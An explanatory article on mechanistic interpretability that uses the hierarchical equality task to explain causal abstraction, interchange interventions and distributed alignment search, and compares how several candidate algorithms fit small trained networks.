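# Competing algorithms that fit the same neural network on the hierarchical equality task

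## What is the hierarchical equality task, and how is a network tested for an algorithm?

The hierarchical equality task is a small test of relational reasoning. The input is a row of four objects, where the first two form the left pair and the last two form the right pair. The correct answer is True if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and False otherwise. So (A, A, B, B) is True because both pairs match, (A, B, C, D) is True because neither pair matches, and (A, B, C, C) is False because only the right pair matches. If the four objects are w, x, y and z, the answer is the truth value of (w = x) = (y = z).

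The task has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by finding the algorithms they carry out. The networks discussed here are chains of layers of numerical units. Each unit's value, called its activation, is a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, usually passed through a simple non-linear function. Small networks learn the task perfectly from examples, and the task is simple enough that a person can write down several complete algorithms for it. Experimenters can then change activations inside a network and check whether it responds as a given algorithm would, but more than one algorithm can pass this check on the same network.

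Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace the task to the psychologist David Premack, who introduced a version of it in 1983. Psychologists took it up because it requires judging a relation between relations, so the answer can't be determined from a single object or a single pair. In the usual experiment, the subject sees one pair and then chooses between a matching pair and a non-matching pair. In the literature they review, humans and chimpanzees succeed, while pigeons and other primates have not shown success. Chimpanzees, and children as young as two, succeed only with some explicit symbolic help.

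Some researchers concluded that the task requires a symbolic architecture, and that neural networks would not generalise correctly. Later work showed that ordinary training produces networks that generalise, provided each object enters the network as a pattern of numbers over several units. It did not establish whether these networks had learned the procedure psychologists had in mind, which is to compare the left pair, compare the right pair, then compare the two results.

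A perfect score does not show which algorithm a network uses. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples in which random vectors stood for the objects. It reached 100% accuracy, including on a test set with vectors that had not occurred in training. This rules out a lookup table of familiar objects, but little else. An algorithm could compute both equalities, compute only one of them, or carry the first object forward and do all the comparing at the end. All three give the right answer on every input, so further testing on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them.

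Inspecting the network's internals without changing them doesn't help much either. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that the weights of a network trained on this task give no insight into whether it implements the psychologists' algorithm. Activations are more informative, but a layer may carry information that later layers never use. To find out what the network uses, one has to change something inside it and see how its answer changes.

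### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Computer programs are causal models, and so are neural networks, where every unit is a variable and the weights determine the rules. The psychologists' procedure, from here on the *both-relations algorithm*, has seven variables. Four are the objects, and two are intermediate variables called left equality and right equality. Left equality is True if the first two objects are the same, and right equality is True if the last two are. The seventh variable is the answer, which is True if the two equalities have the same truth value. An algorithm proposed as a description of the network is a *high-level algorithm*.

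An intervention overrides one or more of the rules. For instance, if we hold right equality at True, it no longer depends on the third and fourth objects, so the answer depends only on the left pair. To intervene on a network, we overwrite the activations of some units in the middle of a run and let the later layers continue from the new values.

Overwriting a unit with an arbitrary number may put it in a state that no input produces, and then it is unclear what the corresponding change to the algorithm would be. The usual solution is an *interchange intervention*. The experimenter runs the system on one input, the source, and records part of its internal state, then runs it on another input, the base, and replaces the same part of the state with the recorded values.

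Geiger's tutorial notebook, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, gives an example for the both-relations algorithm. The base is (B, B, C, D) and the source is (A, B, C, C), and the answer for each is False. In the base, left equality is True and right equality is False. In the source, left equality is False. If we run the base with left equality taken from the source, both equalities are False, so they agree and the answer is True. Neither input produces this answer by itself, so it is a prediction about how the two halves of the computation combine.

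To make the same swap in a network, we need to know which units correspond to left equality. An *alignment* is a hypothesis about this. It assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of units, with no overlap between the sets, and a function that translates the values of those units into a value of the variable. It leaves out any units that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. For the inputs and the final answer, the translation follows from how people use the network. For the intermediate variables, *Causal Abstraction* runs the same input through the network and the algorithm, and translates the values of the units into the value that the variable has on that input. This fails if two inputs produce identical unit values but different values of the variable, in which case the alignment was wrong.

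*Causal abstraction* is the relation that holds when the alignment survives every matched intervention. Let L[i](x) be the state of the network on input x under intervention i, let H be the high-level algorithm, and let τ be the translation from network to algorithm. The condition is

τ(L[i](x)) = H[τ(i)](τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i that has a translation. In words, it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

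A single mismatch is enough to refute this relation. For networks that fit an algorithm only roughly, researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), which is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. The experiments balance True and False answers, so guessing would score about 0.50. IIA compares only final answers, so the intermediate variables affect the score only through the effect that swapping them has on the answer.

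### A network built by hand

The definitions are easier to follow on a network whose workings are fully known. Geiger and colleagues describe one with four input units, two hidden layers of four units each and one output unit. Each input is 0 or 1, so there are only two kinds of object and sixteen possible inputs. These are the weights on the connections into each layer; any connection not mentioned has weight 0:

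- First hidden layer: the first unit receives the first input with weight 1 and the second input with weight −1. For the second unit the two signs are reversed. The third and fourth units receive the third and fourth inputs in the same way.
- Second hidden layer: the first unit receives the first two units of the layer below with weight 1 and the last two with weight −1. For the second unit the signs are again reversed. The third unit receives only the first two, and the fourth only the last two, all with weight 1.
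- Output unit: it receives the four units of the second hidden layer with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99.

To each weighted sum the network applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. The first hidden layer therefore computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If the left pair is equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it is unequal, one of them is 1 and the other is 0. Either way their sum is the absolute difference between the first two inputs, which we can call D₁. In the same way h₃ + h₄ is the absolute difference between the last two inputs, D₂. The second hidden layer takes these sums and computes ReLU(D₁ − D₂), ReLU(D₂ − D₁), D₁ and D₂. The first two of these add up to |D₁ − D₂|, so the output is

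y = ReLU(|D₁ − D₂| − 0.99(D₁ + D₂)).

An output of 0 means True and a positive output means False.

The minus signs in the output unit's weights are essential. A reader who sees these two weights written as 0.99 can check this on the input (0, 1, 0, 1), where both pairs are unequal and the answer should be True. With the minus signs, the sum before the last ReLU is 0 − 1.98, so the output is 0, which means True. Without them, the output would be 1.98, which means False. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction*, which this one simplifies, has −(1 − ε) in the same place, where ε is a small positive number, and the code in Geiger's notebook has −0.999999.

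The size of these weights matters too. If they were exactly −1, an input with one equal and one unequal pair would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the network would wrongly answer True. A value of −0.99 works when the inputs are 0 and 1. But the notebook's objects are pairs of numbers between −1 and 1 with two decimals, and −0.99 would sometimes fail on these because the network would treat a pair that differs by only 0.01 as equal when the other pair differs a lot.

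The base (1, 1, 0, 1) has the same pattern as (B, B, C, D), an equal pair followed by an unequal one. The first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), so D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1. The second hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 1), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means False, the correct answer.

The source is (0, 1, 1, 1), which has the pattern (A, B, C, C). On this input, the network's first hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 0), and its answer is also False. The alignment to test assigns h₁ and h₂ to left equality, with the translation "True if h₁ = h₂", and assigns h₃ and h₄ to right equality in the same way. To swap left equality, we run the network on the base again and overwrite the first two hidden units with the source's values, 0 and 1, which makes the layer (0, 1, 0, 1). The second hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), the sum before the last ReLU is −1.98, and the output is 0. The network's answer is now True,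 which matches the both-relations algorithm's answer after the same swap.

One match could be luck, but in a network this small it is easy to cover all the cases. Everything after the first hidden layer depends only on h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. After the swap, the first sum comes from the source and the second from the base. That leaves four possibilities:

| Left pair of the source | Right pair of the base | Sum before the last ReLU | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
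|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | True | True |
| equal | unequal | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | False | False |
| unequal | equal | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | False | False |
| unequal | unequal | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | True | True |

Sixteen bases and sixteen sources make 256 combinations, 64 for each row of the table, and the answers agree in all of them, so the IIA is 1.00. The network is symmetrical, so the same argument covers a swap of h₃ and h₄, and also a swap of both pairs of units from two different sources. Geiger ran the corresponding test on the notebook's larger network, which has four hidden units for each equality, and reports an accuracy of 1.00 over 2,048 interchange interventions.

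The test can fail even on a network that makes no mistakes on the task. Suppose we had assigned left equality to h₁ alone, and the base is (0, 1, 0, 0), where h₂ = 1, with a source whose left pair is equal. After the intervention, left and right equality are both True in the algorithm, so its answer is True. In the network, h₁ was 0 and stays 0, and h₂ is still 1, indicating an unequal left pair, so the answer remains False. With this alignment, the network and the algorithm agree on 176 of the 256 combinations, an IIA of 0.69. Only the alignment has changed, so a low IIA counts against an algorithm only to the extent that somebody has looked for a good alignment.

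### Distributed alignment search

In the hand-built network, two units encode only left equality. Training, however, tends to spread each piece of information over many units and to make each unit encode parts of several pieces, so there may be no set of units that corresponds to left equality. Even if such a set exists, it can be hard to find. In *Finding Alignments*, Geiger and colleagues note that there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32. They estimate that an exhaustive search would take about nineteen years at roughly a second per candidate.

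They use a very small network to show how a test on individual units can mislead. The task is logical AND: the answer is True if two inputs, p and q, are both 1. The algorithm copies each input into an intermediate variable of its own and then combines the two. The network has two hidden units, which hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

u₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, u₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network answers True if u₁ + u₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose we align the algorithm's first variable with u₁, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, the first variable changes to 1, the second is already 1, and the answer is True. In the network, u₁ changes to 0.60 while u₂ stays at 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the answer is False.

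This mismatch comes from our choice of coordinates, so it doesn't show that the network fails to implement the algorithm. If we rotate the two hidden values back by 20 degrees, we recover p and q. We then swap the first coordinate, which gives (1, 1), and rotate forward again to get u₁ = 0.60 and u₂ = 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the network outputs True, as the algorithm does.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) is a method for finding such a rotation when nobody knows it in advance. The general name for an invertible function that re-expresses the activations of a layer is an *alignment map*, and in DAS the alignment map is always a rotation, in the form of an orthogonal matrix R. The experimenter first chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated dimensions that each variable is to have, which is the *intervention size*. The search starts from a random rotation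 and repeats these steps over many combinations of base and source:

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the activations of the chosen layer in each run.
2. Rotate both sets of activations with R.
3. In the rotated activations of the base, overwrite the dimensions that belong to the variable with the numbers from the source.
4. Rotate the result back with the inverse of R, put it into the layer, and let the remaining layers compute an answer.
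5. Make the matching swap in the algorithm, and measure how far the network's output lies from the algorithm's answer.
6. Adjust R slightly in the direction that reduces the distance.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source).

Here P₁ keeps the dimensions that belong to the variable and sets the others to 0, while P₀ does the reverse. An algorithm with two intermediate variables can have a second source and a third term. The distance in step 5 is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer. Unlike a count of matches, it changes smoothly with R, so gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, can minimize it. After the search, the experimenter counts matches and reports the IIA. A search on the hierarchical equality task took about eight minutes.

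DAS changes only R during the search, so it cannot train the network to follow the algorithm. It could still find a rotation that produces the right answers by exploiting accidental structure in the network. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by running DAS on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and score 50% on the task. The search could not raise the IIA at all when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A high IIA is therefore good evidence that a small network follows the algorithm, but weaker evidence for a very wide one.

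A low IIA can also have more than one explanation. Gradient descent can settle on a poor rotation, so the experimenters ran each search from three random starting points and kept the best result. A rotation can also miss a variable that the network encodes along a curve instead of in fixed directions.

The experimenter writes down the algorithm to be tested, because DAS does not propose algorithms. In step 5, the search tries to match the algorithm's answers, and R becomes the best rotation the search can find for that algorithm. A rival algorithm needs its own search, which ends with a different rotation and a separate IIA.

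## Which algorithms solve the task, and which of them exclude one another?

DAS does not propose algorithms, so an experiment can find only those chosen for testing. In *Finding Alignments*, Geiger and colleagues test the both-relations algorithm and two alternatives, and note that many others exist. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three and defines the variables in each. One of the alternatives singles out the left pair. The task treats the two pairs alike, so the version that singles out the right pair belongs on the list too.

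### Four algorithms for one task

All four algorithms take the objects w, x, y and z as input and return the answer, but they differ in their intermediate variables. In the table, an expression such as (w = x) stands for a truth value.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Rule for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both-relations | L = (w = x) and R = (y = z) | L = R |
| Left-relation | L = (w = x) | L = (y = z) |
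| Right-relation | R = (y = z) | (w = x) = R |
| First-object | F = w | (F = x) = (y = z) |

The *left-relation algorithm* stores whether the first two objects match, then gets the answer in one step from that truth value and the third and fourth objects. This step has to compare the third object with the fourth, but no variable holds the result. The *right-relation algorithm* does the same with the sides exchanged. The *first-object algorithm* stores a copy of the first object and leaves all comparison to the last step. If we substitute the rules in the middle column into the last column, every row becomes (w = x) = (y = z), so all four algorithms are correct on every input. (In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues discuss one more, the *left-and-answer algorithm*, whose intermediate variables are left equality and the answer itself.)

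A variable is a place where an experimenter can intervene. The left-relation algorithm has no variable for right equality, so an experimenter cannot swap right equality. To see which interventions each algorithm allows, take (B, B, C, D) as the base and (A, A, C, C) as the source. The correct answers are False for the base and True for the source.

| Algorithm | Taken from the source | Last step after the swap | Answer |
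|---|---|---|---|
| Both-relations | L, which is True | True = False | False |
| Both-relations | R, which is True | True = True | True |
| Both-relations | L and R | True = True | True |
| Left-relation | L, which is True | True = (C = D) | False |
| Right-relation | R, which is True | (B = B) = True | True |
| First-object | F, which is A | (A = B) = (C = D) | True |

The both-relations algorithm also allows swapping both variables at once, each from a different source. For example, left equality is False in (A, B, C, C) and right equality is True in (A, A, C, C), so swapping in these two values makes the answer False whatever the base is.

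The left-relation row repeats the first row, and the right-relation row repeats the second. Swapping left equality in the left-relation algorithm changes nothing, because the left pair matches in both inputs. But in the first-object algorithm, copying the A from the source into the base breaks the base's match and changes the answer to True. If an experimenter assigns the same part of a network to left equality in one test and to the first object in another, testing both assignments on this base and source will rule out one of them.

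When random vectors stand for the objects, base and source usually have no objects in common. In that case, the new first object never matches the second, so the first-object algorithm answers True exactly when the right pair of the base is unequal. The left-relation algorithm gives the opposite answer when the left pair of the source matches, and the same answer otherwise.

### Dropping a variable

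*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) defines marginalization, an operation that removes a variable from a causal model and connects its causes directly to its effects. In the both-relations algorithm, the third and fourth objects cause right equality, whose only effect is the answer. Removing right equality changes the rule L = R to L = (y = z), which gives the left-relation algorithm. Removing left equality instead gives the right-relation algorithm. If we remove both, only the connection between inputs and answer is left, and every network that solves the task has that connection.

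It follows that a network which fits the both-relations algorithm exactly also fits the left-relation algorithm exactly. Suppose a network passes every test for the both-relations algorithm. Some of these tests replace left equality alone. Right equality then keeps the value it has on the base, so the algorithm's answer is

L(source) = R(base), which is the same as L(source) = (y = z), with y and z from the base.

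The left-relation algorithm gives this same answer after the same swap, and it allows no other swap, so the network passes all of that algorithm's tests too. The experimenter can keep the same rotation and the same dimensions for left equality, and assign none to right equality. The same argument applies to the right-relation algorithm with the sides exchanged. Geiger and colleagues state the general principle that an exact simplification of an exact simplification is also an exact simplification of the original system.

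The argument depends on an exact fit and a shared alignment, so two separate searches may still report different scores.

The converse does not hold between the algorithms themselves. If we treat the left-relation algorithm as the system under test, the both-relations algorithm cannot fit it, because the left-relation algorithm has no variable that could correspond to right equality.

Networks built as a chain of layers are less simple, because later layers cannot read the third and fourth objects directly from the input. Any information they use about the right pair has to pass through the layer that holds left equality. For example, a hidden layer could have nine dimensions, with one holding left equality and the other eight holding copies of the third and fourth objects, since each object is a vector of four numbers in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. The left-relation algorithm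 fits this layer exactly with an intervention size of 1.

The both-relations algorithm does not fit the network if right equality also gets only one dimension. Suppose the right pair is unequal in the base and equal in the source. The swap would have to make the pair equal by cancelling the difference between two vectors of four numbers. Replacing a single dimension can change that difference along only one direction, so in general the two objects still differ and the network gives the wrong answer.

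If right equality gets all eight remaining dimensions, the both-relations algorithm does fit. The same is true in any chain network where the left-relation algorithm fits a layer exactly and we assign the rest of that layer to right equality. When we swap the rest from the source into the base, the layer holds left equality from the base and everything else from the source. We would get the same state by running the network on the source and swapping in left equality from the base. Because the left-relation algorithm fits, we know that the network's output from this state matches what the both-relations algorithm requires, which is the result of comparing left equality from the base with right equality from the source. In a chain network, then, the converse fails only if the experimenter limits the intervention size, or requires that the network has computed right equality and isn't just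 holding two objects it has yet to compare.

These algorithms therefore describe the network in more or less detail, and a good score for one is no evidence against another. In *Finding Alignments*, Geiger and colleagues describe the left-relation algorithm as a model in which only the relation of the first pair is represented. "Only" here describes the algorithm, not the network. The alignment leaves the rest of the layer unassigned, so the fit is compatible with any contents there, including right equality. No swap of left equality can test whether the network also computes right equality.

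Even if the left-relation and right-relation algorithms each fit a network, the both-relations algorithm may not fit with the same dimensions. Suppose a layer holds both equalities and, in other dimensions, a backup copy of each, and the later layers give the right answer unless both equalities differ from their backups. Swapping one equality at a time never creates that situation, so the left-relation and right-relation algorithms each fit. Swapping both at once can create it, so the both-relations algorithm fails. The training data that Geiger and colleagues use for the both-relations algorithm include double swaps from two sources, which can reveal this failure when single swaps cannot.

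### A relation or a stored pair?

The nine-dimensional layer is an instance of a wider problem. Suppose one network has computed left equality in some layer and holds the truth value L there. Another network holds copies of the first two objects in the corresponding dimensions and will compare them later. We swap the whole set of dimensions from a source (w′, x′, y′, z′) into a base (w, x, y, z). In the first network, the new truth value is (w′ = x′), and the answer is

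(w′ = x′) = (y = z).

In the second network, the objects w′ and x′ replace w and x. The later layers compare them and get (w′ = x′), so the same formula gives the answer for every base and every source. Swapping the whole set therefore cannot distinguish a computed relation from a stored pair of objects, however many swaps we try.

The input layer shows how far this goes. It holds the four objects side by side and has computed nothing. Let us assign the first two objects to left equality, the last two to right equality, and repeat the swaps from the table above, with (B, B, C, D) as the base and (A, A, C, C) as the source:

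- Swapping the first two objects gives the input (A, A, C, D), and the correct answer is False.
- Swapping the last two gives (B, B, C, C), which is True.
- Swapping all four gives (A, A, C, C), which is True.
- Swapping only the first object gives (A, B, C, D), which is True.

These are ordinary inputs, and their correct answers match the table line by line. The same holds for any other base and source, because a swap in the input layer always produces another input. All four candidates therefore reach an IIA of 1.00 at the input layer of any network that solves the task on every input, even if the network is a lookup table.

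The formal definition in *Causal Abstraction* excludes this case because Geiger and colleagues let intermediate variables correspond only to units outside the input layer. The problem remains because a hidden layer may do little more than copy the input. If the copy is rotated, DAS can find the rotation that undoes it.

Their theory also explains why so many algorithms fit such a copy. Besides marginalization, it has one operation that merges variables and another that merges values of a variable, and these three operations are enough to build any alignment. An algorithm can simply copy the four objects and do all its comparing in the last step. If we merge the copies of w and x into one variable, its values are pairs such as (A, A) and (A, B). If we then merge all the matching pairs into True and all the others into False, we get left equality. We can safely merge values only if they always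 have the same effect. These do, because the answer depends on whether the left pair matches, not on which objects are in it. Doing the same for y and z gives the both-relations algorithm, and dropping every copy except the first gives the first-object algorithm. All four candidates are therefore simplifications of the algorithm that copies the objects.

Some trained networks do store pairs. *Finding Alignments* also examines BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". An algorithm with a variable for the relation between the two words fitted one layer with an IIA of 100%. A second search, within the dimensions found for that variable, split them almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. The dimensions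 that seemed to encode a relation were therefore a "data structure" holding the two words. On the hierarchical equality task, the same kind of search found no such split.

The second search can succeed where the first cannot because it swaps only part of the set. For example, if the base's left pair is (B, B) and the source's is (A, A), swapping the whole set leaves the pair equal in either kind of network. If the dimensions hold two objects, swapping the half that holds the first object produces the unequal pair (A, B), and the answer changes. If the dimensions hold only a truth value, (A, A) and (B, B) produce the same numbers there, so swapping any part of them has no effect.

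*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses three conditions for whether part of a network represents sameness: the part carries information about whether the objects are the same, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can be wrong. These conditions do not distinguish a variable that holds right equality from a stored pair either, because both meet all three. The variable can be wrong, for example, if we force it to False while both objects are smiling faces. The stored pair also carries the information, later layers use it, and it can be wrong if we put an unequal pair there while the actual inputs are equal.

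### Adding a location to the claim

The same network can follow both the first-object algorithm and the left-relation algorithm. For example, a network could first copy the first object into F, then compute left equality from F and the second object, and finally compare left equality with the right pair. Dropping left equality from this algorithm gives the first-object algorithm, and dropping F gives the left-relation algorithm. The first-object algorithm could then fit an early layer of the network and the left-relation algorithm a later one.

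A claim about one algorithm can rule out another only if it names a layer and says what information about the objects remains there. Suppose someone claims that a certain layer holds the two equalities and nothing else about the input. Then the first-object algorithm cannot fit that layer under any alignment. Take (B, B, C, D) as the base again, and compare two sources, (A, A, C, C) and (B, B, C, C). Both equalities are True in each source, so the layer is in the same state for both, and swapping any given part of it into the base has the same effect whichever source it comes from. But under the first-object algorithm, taking A as the first object makes both pairs unequal, so the answer is True, while taking B leaves only the left pair equal, so the answer is False. The network gives the same output in both cases, so it cannot match both answers.

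The reverse inference is weaker. If a search fails to fit the first-object algorithm to a layer, the layer may still contain the first object's identity, but not in a form separate enough for the search to isolate and swap. Sutter and colleagues give this explanation for their own trained networks, where the algorithm scored near chance although the hidden states still seem to encode the first object.

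### Regrouping binary inputs

So far every candidate has compared the first object with the second and the third with the fourth. With only two kinds of object, there are other ways to do it. Geiger and colleagues introduce the both-relations algorithm as a circuit of three gates with four binary inputs, where each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The hand-built network has binary inputs too. For two bits a and b, the output of such a gate is

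(a = b) = 1 + a + b, counting modulo 2,

so that even numbers count as 0 and odd numbers as 1. If we apply this to the two pairs and then to the results, we get

1 + (1 + w + x) + (1 + y + z) = 1 + w + x + y + z, modulo 2.

With binary inputs, the task becomes the parity of four bits. The answer is True exactly when the number of 1s is even, so the order of the inputs no longer matters. One algorithm compares the first bit with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the results agree. Another does the same but pairs the first with the fourth and the second with the third. It also works to compare the first two bits, compare the result with the third bit, and compare that result with the fourth.

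The regrouped algorithms fit the input layer, as the other candidates do, but the first hidden layer of the hand-built network distinguishes them from the others. In both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), the two values within each pair are equal, so all four hidden units are 0. However, the first and third values match in (0, 0, 0, 0) and differ in (0, 0, 1, 1). An algorithm that compares these values needs a variable that is True for one input and False for the other, but the layer is in the same state for both. No alignment can therefore make that algorithm fit this layer or any later one, although it gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs.

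With three kinds of object, regrouping no longer solves the task. On (A, B, C, C), the correct answer is False. Comparing first with third and second with fourth gives two differences, A from C and B from C, so the results agree and the regrouped algorithm outputs True. Pairing first with fourth and second with third gives the same wrong answer. Of the 81 possible inputs, pairing first with third and second with fourth gives the wrong answer on 24.

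When the objects are random vectors, an object on the left practically never matches one on the right by chance. If the data contain matches only within the left or right pair, a regrouped algorithm, which compares left objects with right ones, would find both of its pairs unequal every time and always answer True. That answer is correct for only half of a balanced set of examples, so a network that solves the task on such data cannot be using a regrouped algorithm.

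### Where the candidates conflict

The both-relations, left-relation and right-relation algorithms are compatible with one another. They conflict only if someone also claims that the network does not compute one of the two relations, or that it computes one of them in a particular layer.

The first-object algorithm can conflict with any of these three, but only at a given layer, depending on whether that layer still represents the first object separately from its relation to the second. Every candidate fits a layer that holds copies of all four objects, but the first-object algorithm does not fit a layer where only the equalities remain.

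With binary inputs, the regrouped algorithms conflict with the both-relations, left-relation and right-relation algorithms because they compare different pairs of objects. A layer that no longer represents the objects, only whether those in each pair are equal, cannot fit an algorithm that pairs them differently.

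## How well did each algorithm fit the trained networks?

In *Finding Alignments*, Geiger and colleagues used DAS to test three of the candidate algorithms on trained networks. In the first hidden layer, the both-relations algorithm reached an IIA of 1.00 and the left-relation algorithm 0.99, while the first-object algorithm stayed near 0.50, about chance level. The both-relations and left-relation algorithms fit much less well in the second and third layers.

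### The design of the experiment

The networks have three hidden layers of ReLU units, each as wide as the input, and an output step that turns the third layer into a probability for each answer. The layers are 16 units wide in the smaller network and 32 in the larger one, so each of the four input objects is a vector of four or eight numbers.

For each algorithm, the experimenters generated 640,000 interchange interventions for the search and 19,200 for testing. The left-relation and first-object algorithms each have one variable, which every example swaps. For the both-relations algorithm, some examples swap one variable and others swap both.

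Each search made at most ten passes through its data. Each published score is the best of three searches on the same trained network, so it doesn't show how much the score would change if the network were retrained.

The published scores also come from the interventions that the search trained on, not from the test set. The risk that memorization inflated them is small, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has 120 adjustable angles and a rotation of 32 dimensions has 496, far too few to memorize 640,000 examples.

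### The scores

Each cell gives the IIA of the both-relations, left-relation and first-object algorithms, in that order. The intervention size is the number of dimensions per variable, so the both-relations algorithm uses twice as many dimensions in total as each of the other two.

| Units per layer | Intervention size | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 / 0.85 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 |
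| 16 | 2 | 0.97 / 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 / 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.57 / 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.52 | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.49 | 0.67 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.50 / 0.52 |

Geiger and colleagues stress that the best alignments are with the both-relations algorithm, which cognitive scientists had widely assumed. Its lead over the left-relation algorithm comes mostly from the 16-unit network, where the first-layer gaps are 0.03, 0.12 and 0.10. In the 32-unit network, they are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.

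The first-object algorithm has an IIA between 0.49 and 0.52 in the first layer at every size. If that layer were a rotated copy of the input, some rotation would give this algorithm an IIA of 1.00. Either the first layer does more than rotate the input, or all six sets of searches failed to find the rotation.

### Why the fit disappears in later layers

The network still answers correctly, so the later layers must carry the information needed for the answer. The third layer's low scores are partly due to the architecture. The output step only takes weighted sums of the third layer's activations and picks the answer with the larger sum. If we swap the dimensions for left equality in this layer, the network's preference for True over False becomes u + v, and it answers True when this total is positive. Here u is the contribution of the swapped dimensions, which depends on the source, and v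 is the contribution of everything else, which depends on the base.

Take one source whose left pair is equal (with contribution u₁) and one whose left pair is unequal (u₂). Take also one base whose right pair is equal (v₁) and one whose right pair is unequal (v₂). The left-relation algorithm answers True when left equality from the source agrees with right equality from the base, so a perfect fit requires

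u₁ + v₁ > 0, u₂ + v₂ > 0, u₁ + v₂ < 0, u₂ + v₁ < 0.

The first two conditions together imply that u₁ + u₂ + v₁ + v₂ is positive, and the last two imply that the same total is negative. So at least one of the four swaps gives the wrong answer under any rotation. If bases and sources are independent and the four combinations are equally common, no rotation can raise the IIA in the third layer above 0.75. The same limit applies to the both-relations algorithm.

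This ceiling applies even if the network computed both equalities in an earlier layer and combined them exactly as the algorithm does. A score of 0.50 in the third layer is therefore not evidence that either algorithm fails to describe the first layer.

This argument does not apply to the second layer, because another layer of ReLU units sits between it and the output step. Even so, the both-relations algorithm reaches only 0.51 to 0.57 there with 16 units and 0.63 to 0.67 with 32. The network may already have begun to merge the two equalities by that layer, or it may still hold them separately in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

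### Comparison with individual neurons

To find out whether the rotations were necessary, Geiger and colleagues also used two methods to look for alignments that assign whole neurons to variables. The first, which they call brute-force search, tries blocks of adjacent neurons and keeps the best. The second method starts from the rotation that DAS found and replaces it with the most similar assignment of single neurons. It pairs the rotated dimension and the neuron that have the largest weight between them, sets both aside, and repeats until none remain. The cells below list the three algorithms in the same order as before.

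| Method | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of adjacent neurons | 0.60 / 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.57 / 0.54 |
| Neurons closest to the DAS rotation | 0.73 / 0.60 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.49 / 0.48 |

In the first layer, the best neuron-by-neuron score for the both-relations algorithm is 0.73, compared with 1.00 for DAS. An experimenter using only neuron-by-neuron methods would have concluded that the network does not follow the algorithm. The learned rotations also turned most of the basis vectors, so DAS had not just selected a few neurons.

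Some set of neurons might still fit despite these figures. The brute-force search tried only 32 blocks, a tiny fraction of the possible sets, in about half a minute. The second method found a set that scored 0.73 when the best block scored 0.60, so the brute-force search missed at least one better set.

The nine numbers in the first row are also given as the brute-force results for the BERT experiment in the same paper, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The paper's discussion of the equality task includes the figure 0.60, which suggests that the row belongs here.

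### What one or two dimensions can hold

A perfect score at size 8 in the 16-unit network does not resolve the stored-pair problem, because eight dimensions can hold two objects of four numbers each. The lower scores at sizes 1 and 2 are more informative on this point.

If the first layer only copied the objects and later layers compared them exactly, swapping one or two dimensions could not make an unequal pair equal, as in the nine-dimensional layer discussed earlier. The swap would fail whenever the left pair is equal in the source and unequal in the base, but could succeed in the other three combinations. If all four are equally common, this network could score at most 0.75. Double swaps would lower the limit for the both-relations algorithm. The trained 16-unit network scored 0.85 for the left-relation algorithm at both sizes, and 0.88 and 0.97 for the both-relations algorithm. In the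 32-unit network, where removing a difference takes eight dimensions, the scores were between 0.92 and 0.97 at sizes 2 and 4.

One or two numbers for each pair are enough to control most answers, so the first layer has already done much of the comparing. A single number could be a truth value, but it could also be the difference between the two objects along one direction, which is zero if they match and almost never zero otherwise. The limit of 0.75 assumes that the later layers respond to every difference. A trained network might not respond to small ones, and it could then score above 0.75 with stored objects.

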